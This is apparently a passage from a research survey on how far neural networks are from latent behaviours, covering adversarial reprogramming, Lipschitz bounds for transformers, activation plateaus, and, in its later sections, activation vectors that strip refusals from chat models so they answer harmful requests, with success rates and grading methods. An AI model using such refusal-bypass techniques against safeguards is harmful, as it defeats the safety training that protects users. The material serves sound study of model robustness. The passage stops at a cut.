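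Researchers took six networks trained on ImageNet and put a small image in the middle of a large frame of coloured pixels. In one task, the small image showed between one and ten white squares, and the first ten ImageNet categories stood for the numbers, so "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. The researchers adjusted the frame until the networks gave the right categories, without changing any weights. With one frame per network, the networks counted squares with 98 to almost 100 percent accuracy. Other frames made them classify new MNIST digits with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and new CIFAR-10 photographs with 59 to 69 percent.

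The frame is the same for every image, so it cannot contain the answers. In a linear network it would be useless, because each score would be the sum of a term from the image and a term from the frame, and the frame would add the same amount to a given score whatever the image showed. In a nonlinear network, the frame can switch hidden units on or off and so change how the network processes the image. A fixed steering vector added to a language model's activations also depends on nonlinearity to change how the model processes its input.

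These perturbations were large. For the digit task, the frame filled about 99 percent of the picture, and its pixels could take any value in the normal range. Elsayed and colleagues also made nearly invisible versions, which still worked but less accurately.

The ImageNet networks may not have had a latent ability to read digits. Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the digits' pixels, which removes any resemblance to photographs. Accuracy stayed at about 97 percent, so the networks were not relying on familiar shapes. The researchers also tested six networks with random weights, and five reached only 10 to 45 percent on ordinary digits, where guessing gives 10 percent. They concluded that the original training mattered, but warned that the low accuracy might have come from badly scaled random weights.

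Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, showed that scaling was much of the problem. The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale activations using averages recorded during training. By default, these layers do nothing in an untrained network because it has no recorded averages. Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing 50 images of random noise through each untrained network, without changing the random weights, and then searched for a perturbation again. The table gives accuracy on MNIST test digits for the four networks that both teams used.

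| Network | Trained, Elsayed and colleagues | Untrained, Elsayed and colleagues | Untrained and rescaled, Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 98% | 45% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 95% | 93% | 89% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 97% | 18% | 91% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 95% | 10% | 72% |

The last column comes from a slightly different method, which blends the digit with the perturbation instead of surrounding the digit with it, so small differences mean little. But most of these random networks read digits correctly about nine times out of ten, even though they cannot have a latent ability to do so in any useful sense.

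Englert and Lazić also proved that a perturbation can do this in the simple case of a random network with one hidden layer and no more hidden units than inputs. For any two-class task of a certain kind, some hidden units happen to push the output towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one. The perturbation lowers the input to the unhelpful units so far that they stay off, and the remaining units perform the task. Choosing which of the network's many random units to turn off requires knowing both the weights and the task.

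Training can even remove these latent capabilities. Englert and Lazić proved that, in the same kind of network, very long training on certain simple datasets leaves every active hidden unit pointing in one of two directions. For many new tasks, no perturbation can then make the network do much better than guessing, although it still performs its original task perfectly. Englert and Lazić did not test this in realistic networks.

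Nobody has found a reliable way to predict when reprogramming will work. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) proposed that it succeeds when the gradients for different inputs point in similar directions, so that one perturbation can work for all of them. Englert and Lazić point out that in those experiments, agreement between gradients was significantly correlated with accuracy only when measured after reprogramming, which is too late for a prediction. Even so, reprogramming can be more accurate than fine-tuning when training data are scarce, according to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022).

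A perturbation that succeeds on new inputs therefore can't just be supplying the answers, but it could still be supplying the method. To test whether it reveals a skill or supplies one, an experimenter can run the same search on a network known to lack the skill and compare the results. In the original experiments, the trained ResNet-152 V2 was 85 percentage points more accurate than the untrained one. When the untrained networks are properly scaled, the difference shrinks to 23 points for that network and to between 6 and 8 points for the other three in the table. Englert and Lazić did not try tasks as hard as CIFAR-10, where training might matter more.

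## A transformer, where guaranteed distances are far smaller than measured ones

The distances reported for image classifiers came from searches, which give only upper limits. A lower limit requires a proof that no shorter perturbation works. The usual proof uses the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between their inputs.

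Suppose a behaviour appears when a score reaches a threshold, and the score is now m below it. A perturbation d can raise the score by at most L‖d‖, so it cannot produce the behaviour unless ‖d‖ is at least m/L. Together with the upper limit from a search, this puts the true distance δ in a bracket:

m/L ≤ δ ≤ size of the shortest perturbation found.

For the linear score used earlier, with a margin of 3 and a gradient of norm 0.5, L is 0.5 and both limits are 6. In a language model, the two limits differ by many orders of magnitude.

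### Multiplying the layers

The standard way to bound L for a deep network is to bound each layer and multiply the bounds. This is valid because a change that grows at most threefold in one layer and threefold in the next grows at most ninefold across both. But 32 layers with a constant of 3 each give 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. A margin of 6 then guarantees only that no perturbation shorter than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ changes the behaviour. If the activation has norm 100, rounding in BF16 can change it by up to 0.4, about 10¹⁴ times the guaranteed distance.

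The product is so large because it is computed as if every layer received the change in the direction that it stretches most. Take a layer that multiplies the first entry of a vector by 3 and the second by 1/3, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Each has a constant of 3, but together they return the input unchanged. Sixteen such pairs have a true constant of 1, so a margin of 6 guarantees a distance of 6, but using the product gives a guaranteed distance of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Savostianova and colleagues' bound on a network's condition number is also a product over layers and has the same weakness.

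Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant instead is impractical because it is NP-hard even for simple networks without attention, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). Transformers also have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. If a layer has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and multiplying 32 such constants gives about four billion.

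Products of matrix norms are more useful over a short stretch of a network. *WARP* (2026) describes a method for correcting a language transformer's mistakes by editing an inner layer. The method guarantees a radius of γ/2L around each corrected activation, where γ is the margin that the edit enforces. L is the product of only two matrix norms, because only two weight matrices and a nonlinearity lie between that activation and the output. The guarantee doesn't cover changes made earlier in the network.

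### Attention

The layer-by-layer method has a more basic problem in a transformer, because self-attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

In a version with one number per token, the output for token xᵢ is an average of all the tokens, with each token xⱼ weighted in proportion to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If three tokens have the values 0, s and −s, the token at 0 gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If it moves slightly above 0, its weight shifts towards s, and its output initially changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving the token from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 0 to about 99. Kim and colleagues proved that the rate also has no upper limit for full vectors, because it contains the variance of the other tokens, which can be arbitrarily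 large.

Real transformers normalise each activation to a fixed length before attention, which bounds the inputs and so guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed that, for inputs of reasonable length, this constant grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens. They measured growth of about n^¼ on real text in BERT and GPT-2. They also constructed inputs that produce √n growth, so the worst-case bound can't be improved much.

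The factor multiplying √n is large. For 1,000 tokens with activations of length 64, the formula allows a constant of about 450,000 for a single attention head, even if its matrices have norm 1. Normalisation adds to the sensitivity, because stretching an activation from length 0.01 to length 64 magnifies any change perpendicular to it 6,400 times.

Later bounds use more information about the particular input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) derives one that depends on how a token divides its attention. Attention is most sensitive when a token splits its weight evenly between two others, and much less sensitive when it puts nearly all the weight on one or spreads it over many. On a vision transformer with 196 tokens, this bound was tighter than earlier ones in every head and layer. However, a constant L that depends on the input can certify a radius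 of m/L only if it holds everywhere within that radius, and a perturbation may shift the attention into a more sensitive pattern.

Work in 2026 has mostly avoided the problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks built from layers with known Lipschitz constants, so that a single run of the network gives a guaranteed distance. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to image classifiers with a billion parameters, but leaves out attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

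### Transformers trained to have a small constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025) kept attention and adapted the rest of the design to it. They capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step, removed the normalisation layers, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average that cannot double the Lipschitz constant. They also divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of the usual √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as activations stay within unit size.

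This worked for a model with two million parameters trained on Shakespeare. With a constant below 2, the model reached 60 percent accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. The table shows the results for a model with 145 million parameters trained on ordinary internet text.

| Cap on matrix norms | Proven bound on L | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
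|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (ordinary baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model matched the baseline only with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With that bound, a margin of 6 would guarantee a distance of 6 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller, since no activation entry exceeded 160 over a batch of 393,000 tokens, but nobody has proved this.

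A bound of 10 on L isn't necessarily a strong guarantee either, because scaling down a model's output scores shrinks L and every margin by the same factor. Judging by its loss, the model with this bound typically gave the correct next token a probability of 1 in 156, compared with 1 in 27 for the baseline, so its margins were probably small.

Models with smaller bounds can still be more robust in practice. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45 percent, one with a bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. Fooling the classifier with the smaller bound took larger changes to the image.

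Every published distance for a language model of useful quality is an upper limit on the true distance. If a search finds the behaviour at distance 4 in one model and 6 in another, the second model may be farther from the behaviour, or the search may have worked less well on it.

### Flat regions around activations

Because proofs guarantee only very small distances, researchers have measured how a model's output changes as they push an activation farther. They usually find that the output hardly changes at first.

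Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, fed ten-token pieces of web text to GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. They took the last token's activation before the second layer and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. To measure the effect, they used the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the model's next-token predictions before and after the rotation. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which changes the activation by 68 percent of its norm. This shows how far a real model is from the worst case that the products assume, although the shortest distance to a different output is smaller, since the directions were random.

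Flat regions surround the activations that a model actually produces. When Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed immediately. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations assembled from interpretable components also lacked flat regions like those around real activations.

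In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern between pairs of real activations. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps. The output typically stayed near the first prompt's, jumped partway through and then stayed near the second's. When two prompts differed only in whether they ended with "mist" or "dust", the smallest Qwen2 model's output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both activations lay in the same region.

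The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported flat regions in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method.

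Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The plateaus remained when they held the outputs of the attention blocks fixed, but disappeared when they did the same to the feed-forward blocks. They also found that the derivatives of the feed-forward blocks were small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary.

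On a plateau, the first-order estimate of distance can therefore be much too long, as it was on the flat part of the logistic curve. It can also be too short. For example, a score of −3 + 2 tanh(z) has a slope of 2 at z = 0, so the formula puts the threshold of zero at a distance of 1.5. But the score never rises above −1, and no push along z can reach the threshold. So a perturbation counts as evidence only if someone has run the model with it at full size.

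Plateaus also make weak perturbations uninformative. An evaluator who pushes a model by 5 percent of the activation's norm and sees no change can't conclude that 50 percent would do little. A wide plateau also doesn't show that a particular skill is far away, because it keeps the current output stable under nearly any kind of perturbation. *Transformer Dynamics (2025)* describes a similar general stability, in which activations that experimenters moved tended to drift back to their usual path, depending on the layer and where they had been moved.

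Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and found that sensitivity to a push varied up to about 70-fold depending on its direction. They rotated activations towards directions for concepts such as gender, and towards other directions, until the output had changed by a set amount. They obtained the concept directions by subtracting the average activations for one set of sentences, such as "She ran home", from those for a matched set, such as "He ran home".

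They then tested whether the models respond differently to concept directions than to random ones. If the response depends only on a quadratic measure of size, an even mixture of two equally effective directions works as well as either alone. Mixtures of concept directions needed a slightly larger push, while mixtures of random directions did not. The fitted exponent for concept directions was about 2.3, where 2 means no difference, which implies a push roughly 5 percent larger. The difference held up across all six models. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen to maximise the exponent did not otherwise behave like concepts, so a high exponent does not identify a concept direction.

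### The same function with different weights

The bounds above also limit the effect of weight changes. Changing one layer's weights changes its output, and later layers can amplify the difference. But the size of a weight change depends on how the weights are scaled, a further problem that no search or proof can fix.

Take a network with two layers of weights, f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x), where the maximum applies to each hidden unit separately. For any positive number α, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). Multiplying W₁ by α therefore multiplies the hidden values by α, and dividing W₂ by α cancels this:

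(W₂/α) max(0, αW₁x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x).

Suppose adding D to W₂ brings out some behaviour. In the rescaled network, adding D/α to W₂/α has the same effect, so the change needed is α times smaller. A change to the first layer has to be α times larger. If the smallest sufficient change has size 4 in the first layer alone and 1 in the second alone, then with α = 1,000 these become 4,000 and 0.001. Rescaling with a large enough α therefore makes the distance to any behaviour that a change to W₂ can produce as small as we like, without changing the network's outputs.

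The distance cannot be increased in the same way, because multiplying it by α in one layer divides it by α in the other. If the two distances are δ₁ and δ₂, the shorter of αδ₁ and δ₂/α is at most √(δ₁δ₂), which is 2 in this example.

Dinh and colleagues used this argument against the idea that networks generalise better when their loss is flat, meaning insensitive to changes in the weights. Rescaling multiplies the gradient for W₂ by α and some second derivatives by α², so it can make a flat network arbitrarily sharp. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) explains that in deeper networks of this kind, each layer can have its own factor as long as the factors multiply to one.

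This exact trick fails in the many language models that use smoother functions than max(0, z), but attention allows others. A token's attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the scores unchanged. Castin and colleagues point out that the adjustable scale in RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, can be absorbed into the query, key and value matrices that follow it. Multiplying that scale by 10 and dividing the three matrices by 10 therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

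Normalisation also makes the absolute size of activations arbitrary. If every layer normalises its input, multiplying the token vectors and everything the layers add to them by 10 leaves the normalised inputs, and therefore the model's outputs, almost exactly the same. The only difference comes from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. But a steering vector then has to be ten times as long to have the same effect.

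### Sizes that survive rescaling

Dividing by the norm of the activation removes this last problem, since the perturbation and the activation are both now ten times as large. RMSNorm also gives some reason to measure activations by Euclidean length. The only linear changes of coordinates that preserve RMSNorm are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and none of these changes the Euclidean size of a perturbation relative to the activation. Rotations can change the largest entry, so a size based on that entry is more arbitrary.

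For weights, relative size works less well. It must be calculated for each matrix separately, because dividing by the norm of all the weights together would still let α shrink the distance. Componentwise measures also handle the rescaling of single hidden units, which relative size misses, but they don't cover every way of rewriting a transformer without changing its output. In the simplest form of attention, one can mix the rows of the query matrix in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the key matrix, which changes individual weights by different percentages.

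Another remedy, called whitening, measures a perturbation against the variation of activations. If Σ is the covariance matrix of activations over ordinary text, the whitened size of a perturbation d is √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), which is its size in standard deviations. A perturbation of norm 6 is 3 standard deviations in a direction where activations have a standard deviation of 2, and 60 where they have a standard deviation of 0.1. Any reversible linear change of coordinates M turns d into Md and Σ into MΣMᵀ. The factors of M cancel, leaving the whitened size unchanged, so whitening removes much more arbitrariness than relative size does.

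The choice of random directions also affects whether a comparison is fair. Heimersheim and Mendel found that random directions had much less effect when drawn without regard to covariance, so a chosen vector looks more special when compared with those than with covariance-matched ones. They originally reported that pushing towards another real activation had more effect than a covariance-matched random push, but Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because of work with Lee. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that another apparent anomaly, the unusually strong effect of certain reconstruction errors, disappeared with a better baseline.

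Whitening is a particular problem for latent capabilities. If a model never shows a behaviour on ordinary text, its activations may hardly vary in the direction that produces it. The whitened distance will then be large, even if the skill is fully formed and a small change to the activations would elicit it. Whitening also requires a population to measure against. Activations provide one, but a finished model has only one set of weights. The spread of weights across many ordinary fine-tuning runs could be used instead, though the result would depend on the choice of runs.

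A third option is to ignore internal size and measure how much the output distribution changes. Dinh and colleagues note that the KL divergence does not depend on how one writes down the weights, so no kind of rescaling affects this measure. But it can fail to distinguish a model that withholds knowledge from one that never had it. If a model complies 1 percent of the time and otherwise refuses, raising compliance to 50 percent gives a KL divergence of 1.6, in natural-log units, in both cases. When measured on the behaviour itself, the distance only restates how much the behaviour changed, which is a forward error.

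Measuring the KL divergence on unrelated prompts is more informative, because it shows how much of the model's ordinary behaviour an edit has to disturb to bring out the new behaviour. But this divergence can be near zero even if the edit wrote the answer into the model, since an edit that affects only one rare prompt disturbs almost nothing else.

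## Refusal in chat models under added activation vectors

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A refusal hides whatever the model knows about the subject, so refused requests are an obvious place to look for latent capabilities. Researchers have found many vectors that stop a model from refusing when they are added to its activations. Reported success rates range from 1 to 100 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers chose the vectors and counted successes.

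### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. When they removed the component along this vector from every activation, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the vector, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

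Removing a direction changes each activation by the length of its component along that direction, so the perturbation is large for some activations and tiny for others.

The effect also depended on the prompt. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several models so that the models could no longer represent the refusal direction, then tested them on 159 harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of the requests without a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), but to only 22.6 percent with its system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. The edited model had apparently lost its trained refusals but could still follow an instruction to refuse. Qwen 7B, whose system prompt contains no such instruction, gave harmful answers to 79.2 percent of the requests with its system prompt and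 74.8 percent without it. The size of the perturbation needed to produce a harmful answer can therefore depend on the system prompt.

### Random vectors

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with 1,000 random vectors, one at a time. They scaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the average activation norm at one layer and added it at every token except special formatting tokens. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests. In the February 2026 version of the paper, harmful compliance rose from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors of 0.75 times the activation norm produced 4.6 percent compliance overall and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, by less than 1 percent.

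Another language model labeled each answer harmful or safe. It was instructed to label incoherent or repetitive answers safe and to ignore disclaimers. People checked 100 of the answers labeled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels. They did not check the answers labeled safe, so the reported rates may be too low.

A random vector with 0.75 times the activation norm is large, but very little of it lies along the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, its component along any fixed direction is typically 0.75/√4,096, or about 1.2 percent, of the activation norm.

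Suppose refusal were a linear score along that one direction, with the same margin for every request. The random vectors' components along it would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 percent of the norm. A success rate of 4.6 percent would then mean that the model complies when the component exceeds about 1.7 standard deviations, or 2 percent of the norm. A vector pointing in the best direction could be nearly 40 times shorter than the random ones and still have the same effect.

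As random vectors got longer, their success rate rose to a peak and then fell as the answers became incoherent. If refusal were linear, the rate would keep rising toward 50 percent, because half of random vectors point the right way. When Korznikov and colleagues tried many vector lengths on a single request, Falcon3-7B's rate peaked at 4 percent with vectors as long as the activation. Llama-3-8B needed vectors twice as long as the activation to reach 8 percent.

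Vectors that worked on one category of request were often hardly more likely than average to work on another, which also counts against a linear score. With a linear score, some vectors would work better than others on every request, and a vector that overcame a firm refusal would overcome every weaker one, even if margins differed between requests. The only sign of a common scale was that vectors that worked on the hardest categories did slightly better on the easier ones.

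The successes were also not spread quite evenly across the vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors worked on at least five of the 100 requests, compared with about 490 expected if every vector had a 4.6 percent chance of working on each request. Some vectors therefore worked on more than their share of the requests.

Compliance also varied with the layer where the vectors were added. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, it peaked at layer 15 and dropped sharply in the late layers. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because refusal forms in the middle of the network. But a vector added late also has fewer layers left to act through, so the drop alone does not show where refusal forms.

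They also tried vectors for recognisable concepts. These came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. On average, the concept vectors raised harmful compliance by only 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors. Of 1,000 concept vectors, 817 worked on at least one request, but the most effective worked on only 35. A vector for "brand identity" was among the effective ones, although the concept has nothing to do with crime. Most of the average effect therefore seems to come from adding any vector of that size.

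### How the counting changes the result

The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, from September 2025, gave the range as 2 to 27 percent instead of 1 to 13. Its main experiments with random vectors used lengths of 1.5 or 2 times the activation norm. The 27 percent figure was Llama-3-8B's rate for requests about malware and hacking, and the model's average over all categories was 17 percent.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, reported much higher rates from what they call "minor" shifts. They gave each random vector the same mean and standard deviation as the activation they added it to. The squared entries of a vector with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ sum to d(μ² + σ²), so each random vector had the same Euclidean length as its activation, and the relative size of these shifts was 100 percent.

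A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation if both have means close to zero. Adding a random vector as long as the activation then turns the activation by about 45 degrees, and adding one 0.75 times as long turns it by about 37. Both angles are close to the roughly 40 degrees at which Heimersheim and Mendel's random rotations began to change the output of GPT-2 small, though they used a different model and rotated only one token's activation.

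On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these shifts succeeded for 96 of 100 requests in at least one of the model's 32 layers, with each layer tried separately. At the best single layer, the rate was 41 percent. If attempts at different layers were independent, a success rate of 10 percent per layer would produce 97 percent over 32 layers, and the 4.6 percent that Korznikov and colleagues measured would produce 78 percent. Gu and colleagues found that the same requests tended to succeed at several layers, so the real gain from repeated attempts is smaller.

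Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The language model that judged these answers agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 sampled answers. If a judge mislabeled 5 percent of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, 81 percent of requests would count as successes at some layer even if the vectors had no effect.

| Experiment | Model | Relative size of vector | What the rate counts | Harmful compliance |
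|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, February 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | average over vectors and requests | 4.6% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, first version | Llama-3-8B | 2 | average over vectors and requests | 17% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, first version | Llama-3-8B | 2 | requests about malware and hacking | 27% |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | best single layer | 41% |
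| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | success at any layer | 96% |

The rows also differ in their requests and judges, so the counting rule does not explain the whole spread. The rate at the best layer also varies with the random seed. Gu and colleagues got 42, 56 and 65 percent when they repeated the experiment with three seeds.

Replacing the random vectors with ones chosen using the model's gradients doubled the success rate at the best layer from 41 to 82 percent. Counting success at any layer, the chosen vectors reached 99 percent in this model and 100 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no safety training, they did slightly worse than random ones at the best layer (64 percent compared with 69). All of these vectors were as long as the activation, so the comparison shows that direction matters in the chat model but doesn't show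 how short a well-chosen vector could be.

### What the vectors act on

If refusal depends on one direction, a vector should weaken it to the extent that it points the opposite way. Korznikov and colleagues compared their vectors with the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The 30 concept vectors that overcame the most refusals had an average similarity of 0.027, and the most effective one had a similarity of 0.005. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, so there was almost no overlap to explain the effect. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the vectors interfere with refusal in some more complicated, nonlinear way.

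Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that overlap predicts the damage well. They tested vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness, on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, the vectors usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the vectors were combined with simple jailbreak prompts, wordings meant to get past a refusal, the change ranged from −50 to +57 points.

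The compliance rate rose when vectors pointed against the refusal direction and fell when they pointed along it. When the prompt also told the model to begin with an agreeable sentence, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. In the smallest model, it explained only 2 percent with that instruction, but 66 percent on plain requests. Each of these fits has only nine points, one per trait, though the pattern held across most models and prompts.

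But the refusal direction may predict the vectors' effects without causing most of them. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector along that direction, the effects shrank by only about 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models. One explanation they offer is that refusal may involve several directions, as studies after Arditi and colleagues' have argued, so a vector that opposes one may oppose the others too. The other is that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

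The two results are less contradictory than they look. Korznikov and colleagues measured overlap with the refusal direction only for the most effective concept vectors, so we cannot tell from their data whether overlap distinguishes effective vectors from ineffective ones. The two results also involve different kinds of vectors. A trait vector, like the refusal direction, is the difference between two average activations, and the two can easily share a component, whereas a random vector in 4,096 dimensions can share very little with the refusal direction. Vectors with a large overlap may work partly by lowering a refusal score, while those with almost none may work by disturbing the model more generally, which takes a much larger perturbation.

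*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two vectors that a developer might add for ordinary reasons, one to make a model more willing to answer harmless requests and one to make it answer in JSON, a common data format. On 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak, the first vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2 to 38.5 percent. This is unsurprising, because the vector is the reverse of a direction for refusing harmless requests. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with refusal, yet it raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0 to 11.5 percent.

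Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions for the same harmful answers, token by token. The KL divergence between them was largest at the first few tokens and then levelled off. This suggests that the vectors mainly change how an answer begins, and the model then continues in a way that fits that beginning. Gu and colleagues found that the divergence grew with each token, but they compared texts that the two models had generated separately, which become less alike once a few words differ.

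The other part of their explanation is that the vectors make the model represent harmful requests as harmless. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from a late layer, the first vector moved 60.8 percent of harmful requests across a line that separated them from harmless ones, and the JSON vector moved 58.2 percent. The plot used t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances, so requests that cross the line in the plot may not cross a similar boundary in the full space. The two percentages are nearly equal, although the first vector did considerably more damage.

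If the model detects harmful requests with a linear score, this account also depends on how much the added vector overlaps with a direction, in this case one for harmfulness rather than refusal. Measuring that overlap for many vectors, including random ones, would test the account more directly than the plot does.

### How the effect and its cost grow with size

Longer vectors should change a behaviour more, but they should also do more damage to the model's other abilities. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived a formula for each effect. Let r be the norm of the vector, the same at every layer that receives one. Let B be the probability of an answer that shows the intended behaviour minus the probability of one that does not, so that B runs from −1 to 1. Their first theorem is

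B(r) ≥ tanh(c·r + arctanh B(0)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse.

The theorem assumes that the activation after the last layer moves in proportion to r, and that this movement raises the score of every token that fits the behaviour, relative to every token that does not, by at least a fixed amount per unit of movement. Each unit of r then multiplies the odds of the intended behaviour by at least a constant factor, which produces the tanh curve. The number c depends on how far the last activation moves and how well the movement separates the two groups of tokens.

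If its assumptions hold, this theorem gives a vector length that is enough to work, while Lipschitz bounds give a length below which no vector can work. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests 1 percent of the time and the vector is meant to produce compliance. Then B(0) is −0.98, and the bound reaches 0, which means even odds of compliance, at r = 2.3/c.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theorem on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat model towards them. In all four cases, B followed a curve of the predicted shape, and r = 2.5 was enough to change B from negative to positive. This r is an absolute norm, so it can't be compared with the relative sizes in the random-vector experiments.

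The fitted values of c ranged from 0.5 to 3, but direct measurements of the quantities behind it gave 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to the direct estimate covering the whole range of r, while most of the change in behaviour happened in a narrower part. For the model that complies 1 percent of the time, the sufficient length is 23 if c is 0.1 and 0.8 if c is 3. The direct measurements also compared the average scores of the two groups of tokens, whereas the theorem requires every pair to be separated. So the shape of the curve is well supported, but the theorem does not yet give a usable distance.

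The second theorem limits the probability P(r) that the steered model answers an unrelated question correctly:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + k²r²/2)).

Here P₀ is the probability without steering, k measures how much the vector disturbs the scores of the most likely answers, and a is a constant below 1. The main assumption is that this disturbance is random, as likely to raise a wrong answer's score as to lower it. Probabilities depend on exponentials of the scores, so raising a wrong answer's score adds more probability than lowering it by the same amount removes. For small disturbances, the net gain to wrong answers grows with the square of the disturbance's size. The bound holds only with a certain probability, which is at least 80 percent if ten tokens make up most of the model's prediction.

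Wolf and colleagues conclude that moderate steering is efficient, because the behaviour improves in proportion to r while the loss of ability grows with r². If the model almost never shows the behaviour, however, the improvement is slow at first, like the loss, because tanh is nearly flat near −1.

The second theorem is weaker than this summary suggests, because it gives an upper bound on accuracy but no lower bound. For a question that the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time, with k = 0.5 and a = 0.5 (about the highest value the results allow), the bound is 89 percent at r = 0 and 82 percent at r = 2.5. It drops below the original 80 percent only when r exceeds 2.8, so up to that point the theorem does not show that steering reduces accuracy. It also does not rule out a sudden collapse. The evidence for a gradual loss comes from the experiments, in which accuracy on three MMLU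 subjects fell slowly near r = 0 and faster at larger r, with fitted values of k between 0.33 and 0.66.

The theorem assumes that the vector disturbs answers randomly only for questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. A vector that makes a model comply with harmful requests may disturb its answers to those requests quite differently, and the theorem does not cover those answers.

### Whether the answers are correct

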